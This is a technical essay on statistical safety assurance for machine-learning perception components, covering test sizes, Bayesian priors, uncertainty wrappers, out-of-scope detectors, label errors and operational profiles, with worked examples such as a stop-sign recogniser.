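The neural network in this example can miss a fairly large share of obstacles because the system around it is redundant. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) sets the tolerable rate at 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour. Each detection module combines the network with conventional image processing and misses an obstacle only if both do. If each method misses 4% of obstacles independently, the module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of them.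 With two obstacles a day, that is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour (the paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which doesn't follow from its own formula). The train carries three such modules and brakes if any of them reports an obstacle. If the modules also fail independently, the rate falls to 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well within the limit.

The network therefore only has to achieve a miss rate of about 0.04. Peleska and colleagues calculate that ordinary random testing would take 367,702 images, because they want to estimate the rate to within 0.001 at a confidence of 0.999. Checking only that the rate is below 0.04 takes far fewer images. If the network misses at most 37 of 1,500 obstacle images, we can conclude with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 0.04. A network with a true miss rate of 0.02 would pass this test more than nine times in ten.

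They also use a bell-curve approximation for the bound, which is harmless with thousands of misses but would be dangerous in a no-failure test. For 6,136 images without a miss, their formula gives an upper bound of 0.00008, while the exact bound is 0.0015.

Their own method divides the space of all possible images into regions. Two images belong to the same region if one can be gradually changed into the other without the network's classification changing along the way. In some regions, the images show obstacles that the network misses. Testers draw batches of images, each large enough to include images from every known region, and count the missed obstacles in each batch. They then compute an upper bound from the average count and its variation between batches. The method conservatively counts images that belong to no known region as misses, much as the stop-sign calculation does for out-of-scope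 demands.

The worked example uses invented rates because no public collection of real obstacles on railway tracks existed. It has ten types of obstacle, with at most two present at a time, and 165 regions of overlooked obstacles. Hitting every region takes 52,617 images on average, and 90,000 were always enough in the simulations. Five batches of that size make 450,000 images, for which the upper bound is about 0.021 when the observed rate is 0.020.

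But this rate is per image, and only half of the images in the example show an obstacle. Per obstacle, the bound is about 0.042, slightly above the 0.04 in the hazard calculation. The difference doesn't matter in practice for the train, which has a wide margin, but using a per-image rate as a per-object rate would double the stop-sign recogniser's permissible miss rate.

The argument for the extra effort is that a random sample might never exercise some parts of the network. Exercising every part helps testers find faults, but it isn't needed for the failure rate, because traffic also rarely hits a region that a large random sample never hits. The plain binomial bound for the same 450,000 images would even be slightly lower. Peleska and colleagues also object that obstacles which look different to people may not be independent samples for a network. That is a good objection to a hand-picked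 collection, but independence in a random sample depends on how the testers draw the images, not on how the network processes them.

### Testing by scenario

Makers of automated vehicles often prefer to test selected difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, because ordinary driving produces few of them. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) argues that this practice lacks a rule for when to stop testing. A maker can cover every scenario on its list and still not know how often the vehicle will fail on the road.

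The quantity of interest is the probability of failure in a scenario drawn at random from real operation. By the law of total probability, this is the average of the failure rates in each condition, weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a tenth of all stop signs are met at night, and the recogniser misses 0.005 of those and 0.0005 of the others. Its overall miss rate is then 0.00095. If the testers take half of their images at night because night is harder, they will measure a rate of 0.00275, almost three times too high. They can correct this by weighting the results, but they need to know what share of stop signs are met at night, and the pass rule of 106 misses no longer applies. They do learn much more about performance at night than they would from a random sample of the same size.

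Testing selected scenarios isn't always the better way to find faults either. Suppose testers divide their effort equally among 20 conditions and a fault occurs in only one of them. That condition gets 50 times as many tests as it would in a random sample if it makes up a thousandth of traffic, but only a tenth as many if it makes up half. And a fault that testers find only by searching rare conditions may hardly affect safety. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of normal operation.

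Simulation adds almost nothing to the upper limit on the failure rate in the paper's example. There, 500 real scenarios contain 17 near misses, a rate of 0.034. A simulator is improved until its rate agrees with the real one to within 0.02, at 95% confidence, and 50,000 simulated scenarios then give an upper limit of 0.0498 for the real rate. The 500 real scenarios alone give 0.0499 by the usual approximation. The simulator helps so little because its possible error of 0.02 is much larger than the sampling error in 50,000 runs. That 0.02 is also ten times the whole stop-sign target. Anyone who wants to replace photographs with synthetic images would have to show far closer agreement, which takes many real photographs.

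In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022) use small alterations to real inputs. For each input, their model combines the share of altered versions that the classifier gets wrong with an estimate of how often inputs of that kind occur in operation. This draws more information from each image than a single pass-or-fail result does. But a thousand altered versions of one photograph still show only one street, and it is hard to estimate how often each kind of image occurs.

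### Starting from prior knowledge

Bayesian methods use what the developer knew before the test, which the Clopper–Pearson bound leaves out. They start with a *prior*, a distribution that gives the plausibility of each possible failure rate, and multiply it by the probability of the test result at each rate. The rescaled product gives the plausibility of each rate given the result. A confidence level describes how often the procedure errs over many tests, whereas a Bayesian can say that this particular recogniser has a failure rate below 0.0015 with a probability of 0.9999, provided that the prior is right.

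If the prior treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the recogniser needs 6,135 failure-free images instead of 6,136. A more optimistic prior reduces the number further. If the developer treats earlier experience as equivalent to 3,000 failure-free images, for example, the test needs only about 3,100 more. But half of the evidence is then the developer's opinion of that experience, which may have been with an older version of the network.

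*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as being 90% sure that the miss rate is at most 0.0005, and the method finds the prior that is least favourable among all those that agree with it. With b for the strength of the belief and a for the rate it concerns, the worst case puts a probability of b exactly at a and the rest just above the required rate r. After n images without a miss, the remaining confidence that the rate is at most r is

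b(1 − a)ⁿ / [b(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − b)(1 − r)ⁿ].

For a = 0.0005 and r = 0.0015, reaching 0.9999 takes about 7,000 failure-free images if the assessor is 90% sure, about 4,600 if 99% sure, and about 2,300 if 99.9% sure. Being 90% sure therefore requires a larger test than using no prior. The method assumes that the remaining 10% of the probability lies just above the limit, where failure-free results take longest to rule it out.

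Strong prior knowledge helps, then, but someone has to justify it with evidence other than the test. Zhao and colleagues (2025) note that Bayesian results tend to be sensitive to the prior, and that finding suitable priors for automated vehicles remains an open problem. For a required rate of 0.0015, I see little reason to defend a prior, since testing a few thousand more images is easier.

### Rates too low to test

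Choosing a test plan is harder when the required failure rate is very low. To support a rate of one in ten million at a confidence of 0.9999, testers need about 92 million demands without a failure. A driver who passes 600 stop signs a year would take more than 150,000 years to pass that many. A single failure would increase the number of demands needed.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that neither testing nor redundancy can establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. If engineers build several versions and test each to a modest failure rate, they can multiply the rates only if the versions fail independently. Showing independence to the necessary precision takes as much testing as showing the required failure rate directly.

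The freight train, for example, has six image-processing channels, and the calculation multiplies their miss rates of 0.04 each. At two obstacles a day, the train's limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows all six channels to miss the same obstacle about once in 830,000 encounters. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to test independence by checking statistically whether the two channels in a module rely on the same parts of an image. This check can reveal a dependence, but it can't rule out one that causes joint misses this rarely. Showing directly that the limit is met, at a confidence of 0.9999, would take about 7.7 million obstacles without a joint miss.

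Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone with no particular prior knowledge of a system sees it run for some time without failing, there is only about an even chance that it will run for the same time again without failing. In the stop-sign test, if all miss rates are equally plausible beforehand, 6,136 images without a miss give a probability of one half that the next 6,137 will also be free of misses. To expect a billion failure-free hours, one would need to have seen about a billion already, or to have had very strong reasons for confidence before the test began.

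The stop-sign target is far from this region but can move towards it quickly. If the vehicle's map lacks one in ten of the signs that the camera misses, the recogniser's target falls to 0.00005. A test without failures would then take about 184,000 images, even with no out-of-scope use. With the current out-of-scope exposure of 0.0005, ten times that target, no test on German streets could support the claim.

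## Crediting checks that act during operation

The target of 0.002 limits only the misses that the recogniser passes on without a warning, but the calculation so far includes every miss. Checks that run while the vehicle is driving can justify counting fewer of them. The recogniser can flag its output when an image is too dark or blurred to trust, and the vehicle can stop relying on the recogniser when the vehicle leaves Germany.

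Let d be the share of in-scope failures that the component flags, and g the share of out-of-scope demands that it recognises as out of scope. If every unrecognised out-of-scope demand still counts as a failure, then

unflagged failure probability = in-scope rate × (1 − q) × (1 − d) + q × (1 − g),

and the required test rate becomes

r = (p* − q × (1 − g)) / ((1 − q) × (1 − d)).

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

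An *uncertainty wrapper* is software that estimates how likely a model's current output is to be wrong. It treats the model as a black box and relies on facts about the situation, such as whether it is raining, how dark it is and whether the lens is dirty.

Developers first use training data to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that groups images on which the model is about equally likely to fail. One group might contain the images taken in the dark and in the rain. They then run new images through the tree, count the model's failures in each group, and compute an upper confidence bound on each group's failure rate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) specifies that these calibration images must represent the intended scope and must not have been used to build the tree. On the road, the wrapper sorts each new image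 into a group and reports that group's bound. The component issues a warning if the bound exceeds a threshold.

Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 German test images are dark and rainy, and the recogniser misses 85 signs in these and 115 in the rest. Its miss rate is 1.7% in the dark and rain and about 0.12% otherwise. A wrapper that warns whenever it is dark and raining flags 5% of the images, and these contain 85 of the 200 misses.

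Groß, Kläs and colleagues tried this on German traffic signs in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They took 1,307 recorded approaches to a sign, each with about 30 images, and added simulated rain, darkness, dirt and other defects in combinations based on German weather records and street locations. Their network misread about 8% of the images. A majority vote over the images seen so far in each approach reduced this to 5.6% on average. They then built a wrapper that also used information from the series, such as how many earlier images agreed with the vote. For 65.9% of cases, it guaranteed an error rate of at most 0.72% with 99.9% confidence.

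That guarantee is weaker than it looks, because the calibration images came from 392 recorded approaches, each reused 28 times with different simulated conditions. Groß and colleagues found that errors within an approach depend strongly on one another, so it makes more sense to count approaches than images. Even if all 392 approaches had been in the best group and had no errors, they would support a rate no lower than about 0.017 at that confidence.

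Group size also limits how low an error rate the wrapper can support. Groß and colleagues required at least 200 calibration cases per group, and 200 cases without an error support an upper bound of 0.034 on the error rate at 0.999 confidence. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applies the method to a model that identifies cell types, accepts groups of 50 for some types and a confidence of 0.99. Fifty error-free cases then support a bound of only about 0.09. To support a miss rate of 0.0015 at 0.9999 confidence, a group would need at least 6,136 images. A developer who only wants credit for warnings can avoid this problem, because the wrapper then doesn't have to establish a low error rate for any group. It has to pick out the images on which the model often fails, and the test measures how well it does so.

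### Credit for flagged failures

In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the recogniser misses about 200 signs in 100,000 images, and the component flags 85 of these misses, a share of 0.425. Because 200 failures are a small sample, the binomial method gives a lower bound of only about 0.30 for d at a confidence of 0.9999. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, as if 0.30 were an upper limit, but describes it correctly in words. With this credit, the required test rate rises from 0.0015 to about 0.0021.

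The published formula for this step contains a small error. It gives

r = (p* − q) / (1 − q − d),

whereas the correct denominator is (1 − q) × (1 − d). An in-scope failure can happen only on the share 1 − q of demands, so the flagged failures make up in-scope rate × (1 − q) × d of all demands. Kläs and colleagues leave out the factor 1 − q when they subtract them, and so subtract slightly too much. In the example, this makes the required rate too lenient by about one miss in two million. The error grows as d approaches 1. With q at 0.0019 and d at 0.99, the published formula permits a miss rate 23% too high.

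The recogniser in the example does not meet even the relaxed rate. In a test of 100,000 images, a limit of 0.0021 permits 161 misses. The recogniser made about 200, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0026.

A better model would miss fewer signs, leaving fewer failures from which to measure d. Suppose the out-of-scope exposure is 0.0015, so that the required rate without warnings is 0.0005. A recogniser that misses 40 signs in 100,000 has an upper bound of 0.00069 and needs some credit for warnings to pass. If the component flags 17 of the 40, the observed share is again 0.425, but with so few failures it supports a d of only about 0.17. Multiplying 0.00069 by 0.83 gives about 0.00057, which is still above the required 0.0005.

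### Counting unflagged failures directly

The developer can avoid estimating d by testing the model and the wrapper together and counting the misses that come without a warning. The target concerns these unflagged failures, and each test image either produces one or doesn't, so the binomial bound applies to this count just as it does to the count of all misses.

In the published example, 115 of 100,000 test cases are misses without a warning, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0016 on the unflagged miss rate. Multiplying the bound of 0.0026 on all misses by the bound of 0.70 on the unflagged share gives about 0.0018. The product is higher because it assumes that the sample was misleading about both the number of misses and the share flagged. Counting unflagged misses directly also uses up the permitted chance of error once rather than twice.

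The recogniser still fails because it has 115 unflagged misses in 100,000. Without a check on out-of-scope use, the limit on the rate of unflagged misses is 0.0015, which permits 106. Counting unflagged misses directly does change the result for the recogniser with 40 misses. Its 23 unflagged misses give an upper bound of 0.00047, which is within the limit of 0.0005.

The count is valid only if the developers finalize the wrapper and its warning threshold before the test. Lowering the threshold afterwards until the wrapper flags nine of the 115 remaining misses would be like retraining the model on the test images, so any change to the wrapper requires a new test sample.

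A separate estimate of d is still useful during development because it shows whether a failed component needs a better model or a better wrapper. However, neither d nor the direct count measures how often the component warns for no reason, so a component could avoid all unflagged failures by flagging every image.

### Recognising that the vehicle has left Germany

The vehicle can use a satellite receiver and a map to determine which country it is in. Half of the out-of-scope demands in the example happen abroad, and Kläs and colleagues assume that the position check recognises 99% of these. That gives g = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The unrecognised out-of-scope demands then make up 0.0005 × 0.505, or about 0.00025, of all demands. Together with a d of 0.30, this raises the required test rate from about 0.0021 to 0.0025.

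If we count unflagged misses directly, the limit on their rate rises from 0.0015 to about 0.00175. A test of 100,000 images may then contain up to 127 unflagged misses, so the recogniser, which had 115, passes. It would narrowly fail if we instead bounded its rate by the product of two bounds, which is 0.0018.

The developer also needs evidence for the 99%. A receiver may have no signal in a tunnel under the border, or may still report the last position in Germany after the car leaves a ferry. Such a fault can affect several stop signs on one trip, so the developer should count trips rather than signs. At a confidence of 0.9999, showing that the check works on at least 99% of trips takes 917 trips without a fault, and showing 90% takes 88. The difference hardly matters here, because the limit on unflagged misses is 0.00173 with 90% and would be 0.00175 with a perfect check.

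A check that recognises more ways of leaving the scope would help more. In the made-up breakdown of exposure above, private ground such as factory yards accounts for 0.00012 of demands. If the map also recognises 90% of these demands, g rises from 0.495 to 0.71, and the limit on unflagged misses rises to about 0.00186. However, no position check can recognise departures that don't depend on location, such as a new sign design on a German street.

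### Why learned detectors get no numerical credit

Researchers have built many out-of-distribution detectors, mostly with machine learning, which judge how unusual an image looks and might catch these remaining cases. Kläs and colleagues recommend using them as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to give them any numerical credit. Developers have a representative sample of what lies inside the scope, so they can measure how often a detector raises a false alarm on German stop signs. They can also compare detectors on a given collection of strange images. But they have no representative sample of what lies outside the scope, so they can't say what share of all out-of-scope demands a detector would recognise.

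The review by Hodge and colleagues supports this view, though it also recommends that developers specify a true positive rate and a false positive rate for a detector. It reports that performance depends heavily on which out-of-distribution samples researchers choose for the evaluation. Detectors that learn from known examples of unusual data can do well on those and poorly on new kinds. Inputs that look much like the training data but mean something different are especially hard, and a redesigned stop sign could easily be one. One method in the review recognises more than 90% of such difficult images, but only after its users name the unusual classes, and a detector is needed mainly for inputs that developers cannot name in advance.

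*SafeML*, which Kläs and colleagues mention as an example, checks inputs in batches rather than one at a time. For each feature, it compares the distribution of recent values with that in the training data and raises an alarm if the distance between them exceeds a threshold. Users originally had to choose the batch size and threshold themselves. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) proposed a procedure for choosing both and tried it in a driving simulator, with a model that classified driving as safe, moderate or dangerous. A statistical calculation gave a batch size of 91 samples, which they raised to 120, or four seconds at 30 images per second. For the threshold, they started with the distance between misclassified data and training data, then raised it in small steps and counted the right and wrong alarms. They compared batches in which the model got 80% of the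 cases right with batches in which it got none right, and left out everything in between. Even so, the balance of right and wrong alarms was much worse for dangerous driving than for moderate driving.

They also tested SafeML on German traffic signs. Their network classified 99.73% of the images correctly, which left too few errors for a test, so they removed one class of sign from the training data and treated it as out of scope. This lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. With a suitable threshold, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect classifications. But this result concerns one missing class that the researchers chose, so it gives no recognition rate for French streets, dirty lenses or future sign designs.

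The batches are also a poor fit for the stop-sign example. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in four seconds, so it could pass a redesigned sign before the batch is full. Most images in the batch would show an ordinary street. SafeML is better suited to slower changes, such as those on a long drive through a foreign country. According to *Q-SafeML* (2025), the German specification DIN SPEC 92005 cites SafeML as a technique for quantifying uncertainty in machine learning, but choosing the threshold is still difficult.

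*Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) builds on SafeML. Fraunhofer IESE, the research institute behind much of this work, presents it in *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* as a way to quantify scope compliance during operation, again with traffic signs as the example. The resulting number would be useful if it were the probability that the vehicle is outside its scope. To convert a distance into that probability, the developer must know how often out-of-scope inputs produce such a distance and how often those inputs occur, but nobody can determine the first by sampling before release.

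### Evidence from runway images

Dario and colleagues added three checks to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. A position check compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the approach path in the specification. An image check rejects images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) or amount of edge detail. A network check looks for unusual values in the network's last layer before the output.

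The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The three checks together caught 48% of these errors, which made up 9.7% of all images. They also rejected images that the network had got right, which made up another 31.1%. Rejecting the same total share of images, 41%, at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three checks.

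The position check hardly reduced the error rate by itself. The network was wrong on 22% of the images that the check rejected as out of scope and on 20% of the rest. In the stop-sign calculation, a position check gets a large credit because every out-of-scope demand that goes undetected counts as a failure. If the recogniser did almost as well in France as in Germany, the check would prevent few actual misses.

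Dario and colleagues then degraded the test images in 15 ways. The results for five conditions show how much a detector's apparent performance depends on what its developers test it with:

| Condition | Images the network gets wrong | Images the image check rejects | Network errors that the network check catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No degradation | 20% | 19% | 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% |
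| Medium fog | 26% | 79% | 22% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 22% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 6% |

Frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the image check rejected no more images than before. Developers who tested the check only with noise or defocus blur would have concluded that it recognises every kind of degradation. Nor can they correctly average the results in the table, because nobody knows in what proportions these degradations and the untested ones will occur.

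This supports giving learned detectors no blanket credit for inputs outside the scope. French stop signs are again an exception, because testers can run the recogniser and the detector together on a random sample of them and count the misses that the detector fails to flag.

After release, the fleet can also provide the sample that was missing before. At an exposure of 0.0005, a random sample of 100,000 demands contains about 50 that are out of scope. If the detector recognised 45 of them, this would support a g of about 0.66 at a confidence of 0.9999. The developer can also count the five unrecognised demands directly, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0002 on the share of all demands that are both out of scope and unrecognised. This bound replaces q × (1 − g) in the calculation, so the developer needs no separate estimate of q or g. Like any estimate from fleet records, it requires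 independent demands and doesn't cover later sign designs.

### False alarms

The safety test contains only images with a stop sign, but most false alarms happen where there is none. The recogniser correctly reports no sign there, but the wrapper may still warn that the report is doubtful. Suppose a driver passes 600 stop signs a year and 15,000 junctions without one. The wrapper that warns in the dark and rain flags about one missed sign every two years. If it is dark and raining at 5% of the junctions without a stop sign, the wrapper gives 750 unnecessary warnings a year, or about 1,500 for every miss it catches.

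Out-of-scope detectors have the same difficulty, because they look for something rare. If a detector recognises 90% of out-of-scope demands and wrongly flags 1% of in-scope ones, an exposure of 0.0005 leads to about 22 false alarms for every correct alarm. Inputs can also be unusual in ways that are irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues mention a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ceilings, but its neural network may become very uncertain there.

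The acceptable number of false alarms depends on their consequences. Hodge and colleagues warn that too many make a system slow and cause its operators to distrust it. A driver who has received hundreds of unnecessary requests to take over may ignore a necessary one. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. The developer should therefore set a limit on false alarms before the test and measure them on ordinary driving as well as on stop signs.

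### What the vehicle does after a warning

A flagged miss is left out of the calculation only because the vehicle is supposed to handle it. The vehicle can slow down or ask the driver to take over. Kläs and colleagues also suggest switching to a less capable but proven algorithm or performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping at the side of the road.

Any of these can fail, and the vehicle's risk budget has to include that failure. In the example, the component flags 85 misses per 100,000 signs. If the response fails in one of ten such cases, the vehicle would, without another safeguard, drive through 0.000085 of all stop signs, which is 17 times the limit of 0.000005 derived earlier. To meet the limit, the digital map or another safeguard would have to catch 16 of every 17 of these cases.

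The vehicle's response also has to suit how often the warning occurs. With 750 false alarms a year, slowing down at every dark and rainy junction is tolerable, but stopping abruptly isn't. When the vehicle leaves Germany, it can ask the driver to take over once, at the border, instead of warning at every sign.

### Checks that fail on the same images as the model

A check adds little protection if it fails when the model does. The check that reads the runway network's last layer caught a much smaller share of errors on images with strong noise than on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues attribute this to the check's dependence on the network, which makes the check sensitive to the same disturbances.

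The stop-sign recogniser's d therefore applies only to the mixture of conditions in the test. Suppose a change in that mixture doubles the miss rate from 0.002 to 0.004 and lowers the share of misses that are flagged from 42.5% to 10%. The rate of unflagged misses then more than triples, from 0.00115 to 0.0036.

An uncertainty wrapper doesn't use the network's internal values, but it can depend on the same camera. If it estimates rain and darkness from the camera image, a dirty lens may hide both the stop sign and the rain. A rain sensor and a clock would be safer sources. The position check doesn't need the camera, but it may share a receiver with the digital map that serves as the vehicle's second source of stop signs. If the receiver still reports a German road after the car has reached France, the check doesn't detect that the component is out of scope, and the vehicle looks up stop signs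 at the wrong location on the map.

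## Allowing for defects in the test data

The test calculation so far assumes that every image is labelled correctly, that the images represent German traffic, and that each image is a separate trial. Real test data rarely meet these conditions. Kläs and colleagues therefore include the defects in the calculation, but they only work this out for wrong labels, and mention biased collection and correlated images without quantifying either. They object to the alternative of arguing that the developers made the data as good as was reasonably practicable, because it treats the remaining defects as negligible. In their experience, data with negligible defects would usually cost far more than anyone could reasonably spend.

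### Wrong labels

Let l be the *label-fault rate*, the share of test cases whose recorded correct answer is wrong. The test can overlook a true failure only if the label is wrong, so

true failure rate = P(failure that the test records) + P(failure that the test overlooks) ≤ measured failure rate + l.

The bound requires no assumption about how label faults and model failures are related. This is an advantage, because images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the model too.

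If one test label in a thousand is wrong (l = 0.001) and the model is never used out of scope, the limit on the measured miss rate falls from 0.002 to 0.001. In a test of 100,000 images, this lowers the permitted misses from 149 to 64. (Kläs and colleagues require fewer than 64, which is again one miss stricter than the exact calculation.) With an out-of-scope exposure of 0.0005, the limit falls from 0.0015 to 0.0005, and the permitted misses fall from 106 to 25. The label errors therefore lower the limit by twice as much as the out-of-scope exposure does.

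The published method also subtracts l after giving credit for runtime warnings, which lowers the limit from 0.0021 to 0.0011. This assumes the component flags overlooked failures as often as recorded ones. If it flags none of the overlooked ones, the limit is only (0.0015 − 0.001)/0.7, or about 0.0007. Counting unflagged misses directly avoids this assumption, but the allowance for labels still makes the test much stricter. With the position check, the test permitted 127 unflagged misses and the recogniser passed with 115, but subtracting l reduces the number permitted to 44.

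### Which label faults hide a missed sign

The bound is correct, but in the stop-sign example it is easy to apply to the wrong images. The test set contains only images that annotators labelled as showing a stop sign, so a wrongly labelled image in this set shows no stop sign and cannot hide a missed one. If the recogniser correctly reports no sign, the test records a miss that never happened. If it reports a sign, that is a false alarm, which the example does not cover.

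Suppose 100 of the 100,000 test images show no stop sign, so that l is 0.001. A perfect recogniser would have 100 recorded misses. It would pass under the original limit of 149 but fail under the limit of 64 that applies once the developer subtracts l. The deduction is meant to allow for real misses that the test overlooked, but these label faults cause the test to record false misses.

Such images can lower the measured miss rate only by adding trials that contain no real sign. If the recogniser reports a sign in all 100, the test counts 100,000 trials but contains only 99,900 real signs. The measured miss rate is then too low by a thousandth of its value, for example 0.0015 instead of 0.0015015, which is negligible.

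The dangerous fault is a real stop sign that the annotators overlooked. Its image never enters the test set, so nobody can find the fault by checking the set. If annotators overlook a share h of all real stop signs, and the recogniser might miss every one of those,

true miss rate ≤ measured miss rate × (1 − h) + h.

This has the same form as the equation for out-of-scope use. With h = 0.001, the test again allows 64 misses, so the published figure still holds. But the developer must estimate how many stop signs are missing from the test set, rather than how many of its labels are wrong.

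After the test, the developer can correct the false misses by having reviewers remove images that show no stop sign. The reviewers should see the recorded misses mixed with images the recogniser got right, without knowing which are which, because otherwise they may be tempted to remove difficult signs too. Doubtful cases should still count as misses. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) applies a similar rule to uncertain failure records. It calculates the confidence for every record that could be true and uses the lowest value.

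### Estimating how many signs the annotators overlooked

Labellers often overlook objects, even in well-known datasets. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had four datasets relabelled, with at least 11 people judging each object. They then asked experts to look for objects still missing from the labels. In 500 images from the street-scene dataset Cityscapes, the original labels lacked 11.1% of the visible objects and the new labels lacked 3.8%. Only about 0.1% of the original Cityscapes labels had the wrong class.

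Even 3.8% is 19 times the recogniser's whole target. The figure doesn't transfer to stop signs, because they are designed to be conspicuous and many of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. But it does suggest that a developer should worry more about overlooked signs than about signs labelled as the wrong kind.

The estimate also depends on which objects count. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) estimates that the original labels in KITTI, another collection of street scenes, miss between 42 and 683 pedestrians, depending on the minimum pedestrian size and on how certain the annotators must be. The makers of the recogniser therefore need to specify the distance at which a stop sign counts as a demand. Annotators who see the whole approach to an intersection can identify the sign in the closest image and then label it in the earlier ones.

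Kläs and colleagues suggest estimating l from the agreement between several annotators. For overlooked signs, two annotators can search the same images independently. If the first annotator's success on a sign tells us nothing about the second's, then

signs that both overlook ≈ (signs only the first finds × signs only the second finds) / signs both find.

Suppose both annotators find the same 98,500 signs, and each finds another 500 that the other overlooks. The formula estimates that both have overlooked only two or three signs. But suppose there are 100,000 signs, of which 2,000 are partly hidden behind branches, and each annotator has an even chance of finding each hidden sign. On average, they would produce the same counts while both overlooking 500 signs, about 200 times the estimate. The true h would be 0.005, more than the whole target. Comparing two annotators' labels can therefore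 show that labelling is poor, but it can't show that h is tiny unless the annotators overlook different signs.

The annotators also need to work without seeing each other's answers. Penquitt and colleagues found that people tend to confirm a class suggested to them, although this effect was weak or absent in KITTI. Letting the recogniser suggest where the signs are would be worse, because the annotators might then miss the same signs it does.

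A list of signs from another source, such as a road authority's register, gives better evidence. If the developer selects 9,206 encounters with registered signs at random and the annotators have labelled the sign in every one, h is at most 0.001 for registered signs at a confidence of 0.9999. This bound doesn't cover temporary signs missing from the register, but reviewers can look for those in the images labelled as having no sign. If there are 900,000 such images and 100,000 labelled signs, an h of 0.001 corresponds to about 100 overlooked signs. To rule that out at the same confidence, reviewers would have to check around 80,000 of the images without finding a sign.

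### When the test images have the wrong mix

Correctly labelled images can still give the wrong failure rate if their mix differs from that in traffic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a representative sample would be 90.7%. If the makers have promised 90%, the second tester will wrongly reject the classifier.

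As in scenario-based testing, the correction is to weight each condition's failure rate by its frequency in use. Engineers call this set of frequencies an *operational profile*. The recogniser that misses 0.005 of stop signs at night and 0.0005 by day shows what happens when the profile is wrong:

| Share of stop signs met at night | Overall miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0007 |
| 10% | 0.0010 |
| 20% | 0.0014 |
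| 30% | 0.0019 |

If the developer assumes that 10% of use is at night and the true share is 30%, the recogniser appears to meet the limit of 0.0015 but doesn't. The error in the overall miss rate is the error in the share multiplied by the difference between the night and day miss rates, here 0.2 × 0.0045 = 0.0009. A wrong usage profile would cause no error if the two miss rates were equal, so improving the recogniser at night also makes the result less sensitive to the profile.

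The profile usually comes from a log of past use. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) divides the demands into groups of similar difficulty and estimates each group's share from such a log. It warns that a single prior belief about usage is rarely defensible when the log is short, so it uses a set of priors instead. Sampling error can matter even more. If 10 of 100 logged stop signs were passed at night, the 95% confidence interval for the true night-time share runs from about 5% to 18%. The recogniser's estimated miss rate can then be anywhere from 0.0007 to 0.0013, even if the developer knows the day and night miss rates exactly.

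The profile can also change after release. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) proposes monitoring it and adding tests where needed. If a condition with share w has had t tests without a failure, it contributes w/(t + 2) to the estimated failure rate. Suppose the recogniser has passed 9,000 tests by day and 1,000 at night, matching a night share of 10%. If that share rises to 30%, the estimate almost doubles, from 0.00020 to 0.00038, without any new failure. About 1,460 further night tests without a failure would return it to 0.00020. These figures are average estimates, so a claim at 0.9999 confidence would need many more tests.

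### Building a model of the operating conditions

A profile for many conditions at once is much harder to write down. Wiesbrock, whose main example is an automatic train, starts with an *ontology*, a structured description of the objects and conditions that can occur. The modeller divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind, and gives the overall frequency of each class. Weather tables supply many of these frequencies.

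The modeller then describes how the properties depend on one another. For example, a rule might exclude snow in warm weather, and a curve might relate temperature to the time of day. An algorithm calculates a joint distribution that keeps the stated overall frequencies and follows these relationships as closely as possible, with an adjustable amount of random variation. Testers can then draw random combinations of conditions from this distribution and find or generate matching images.

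The overall frequency of each condition can't show whether the recogniser meets its target, because the miss rate also depends on how often the conditions occur together. The recogniser misses 1.7% of signs when it is both dark and rainy, and about 0.12% otherwise. If it is dark for 20% of demands and rainy for 10%, the two could coincide for between 0% and 10% of demands. The overall miss rate could then be between 0.12% and 0.28%, a range that includes the target. If darkness and rain are independent, they coincide for 2% of demands and the miss rate is about 0.15%.

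Wiesbrock would ideally refine the classes until the failure rate within each one is uniform. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that any approximation of the real distribution is better than none. That is a fair argument against a haphazard collection of images, but a random sample from the fleet needs no model of the distribution and also contains combinations that no modeller thought of.

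### Deciding when to stop testing

Wiesbrock offers two rules for the number of randomly drawn test cases, n. One limits the uncertainty of the measured failure rate p̂ to a margin d:

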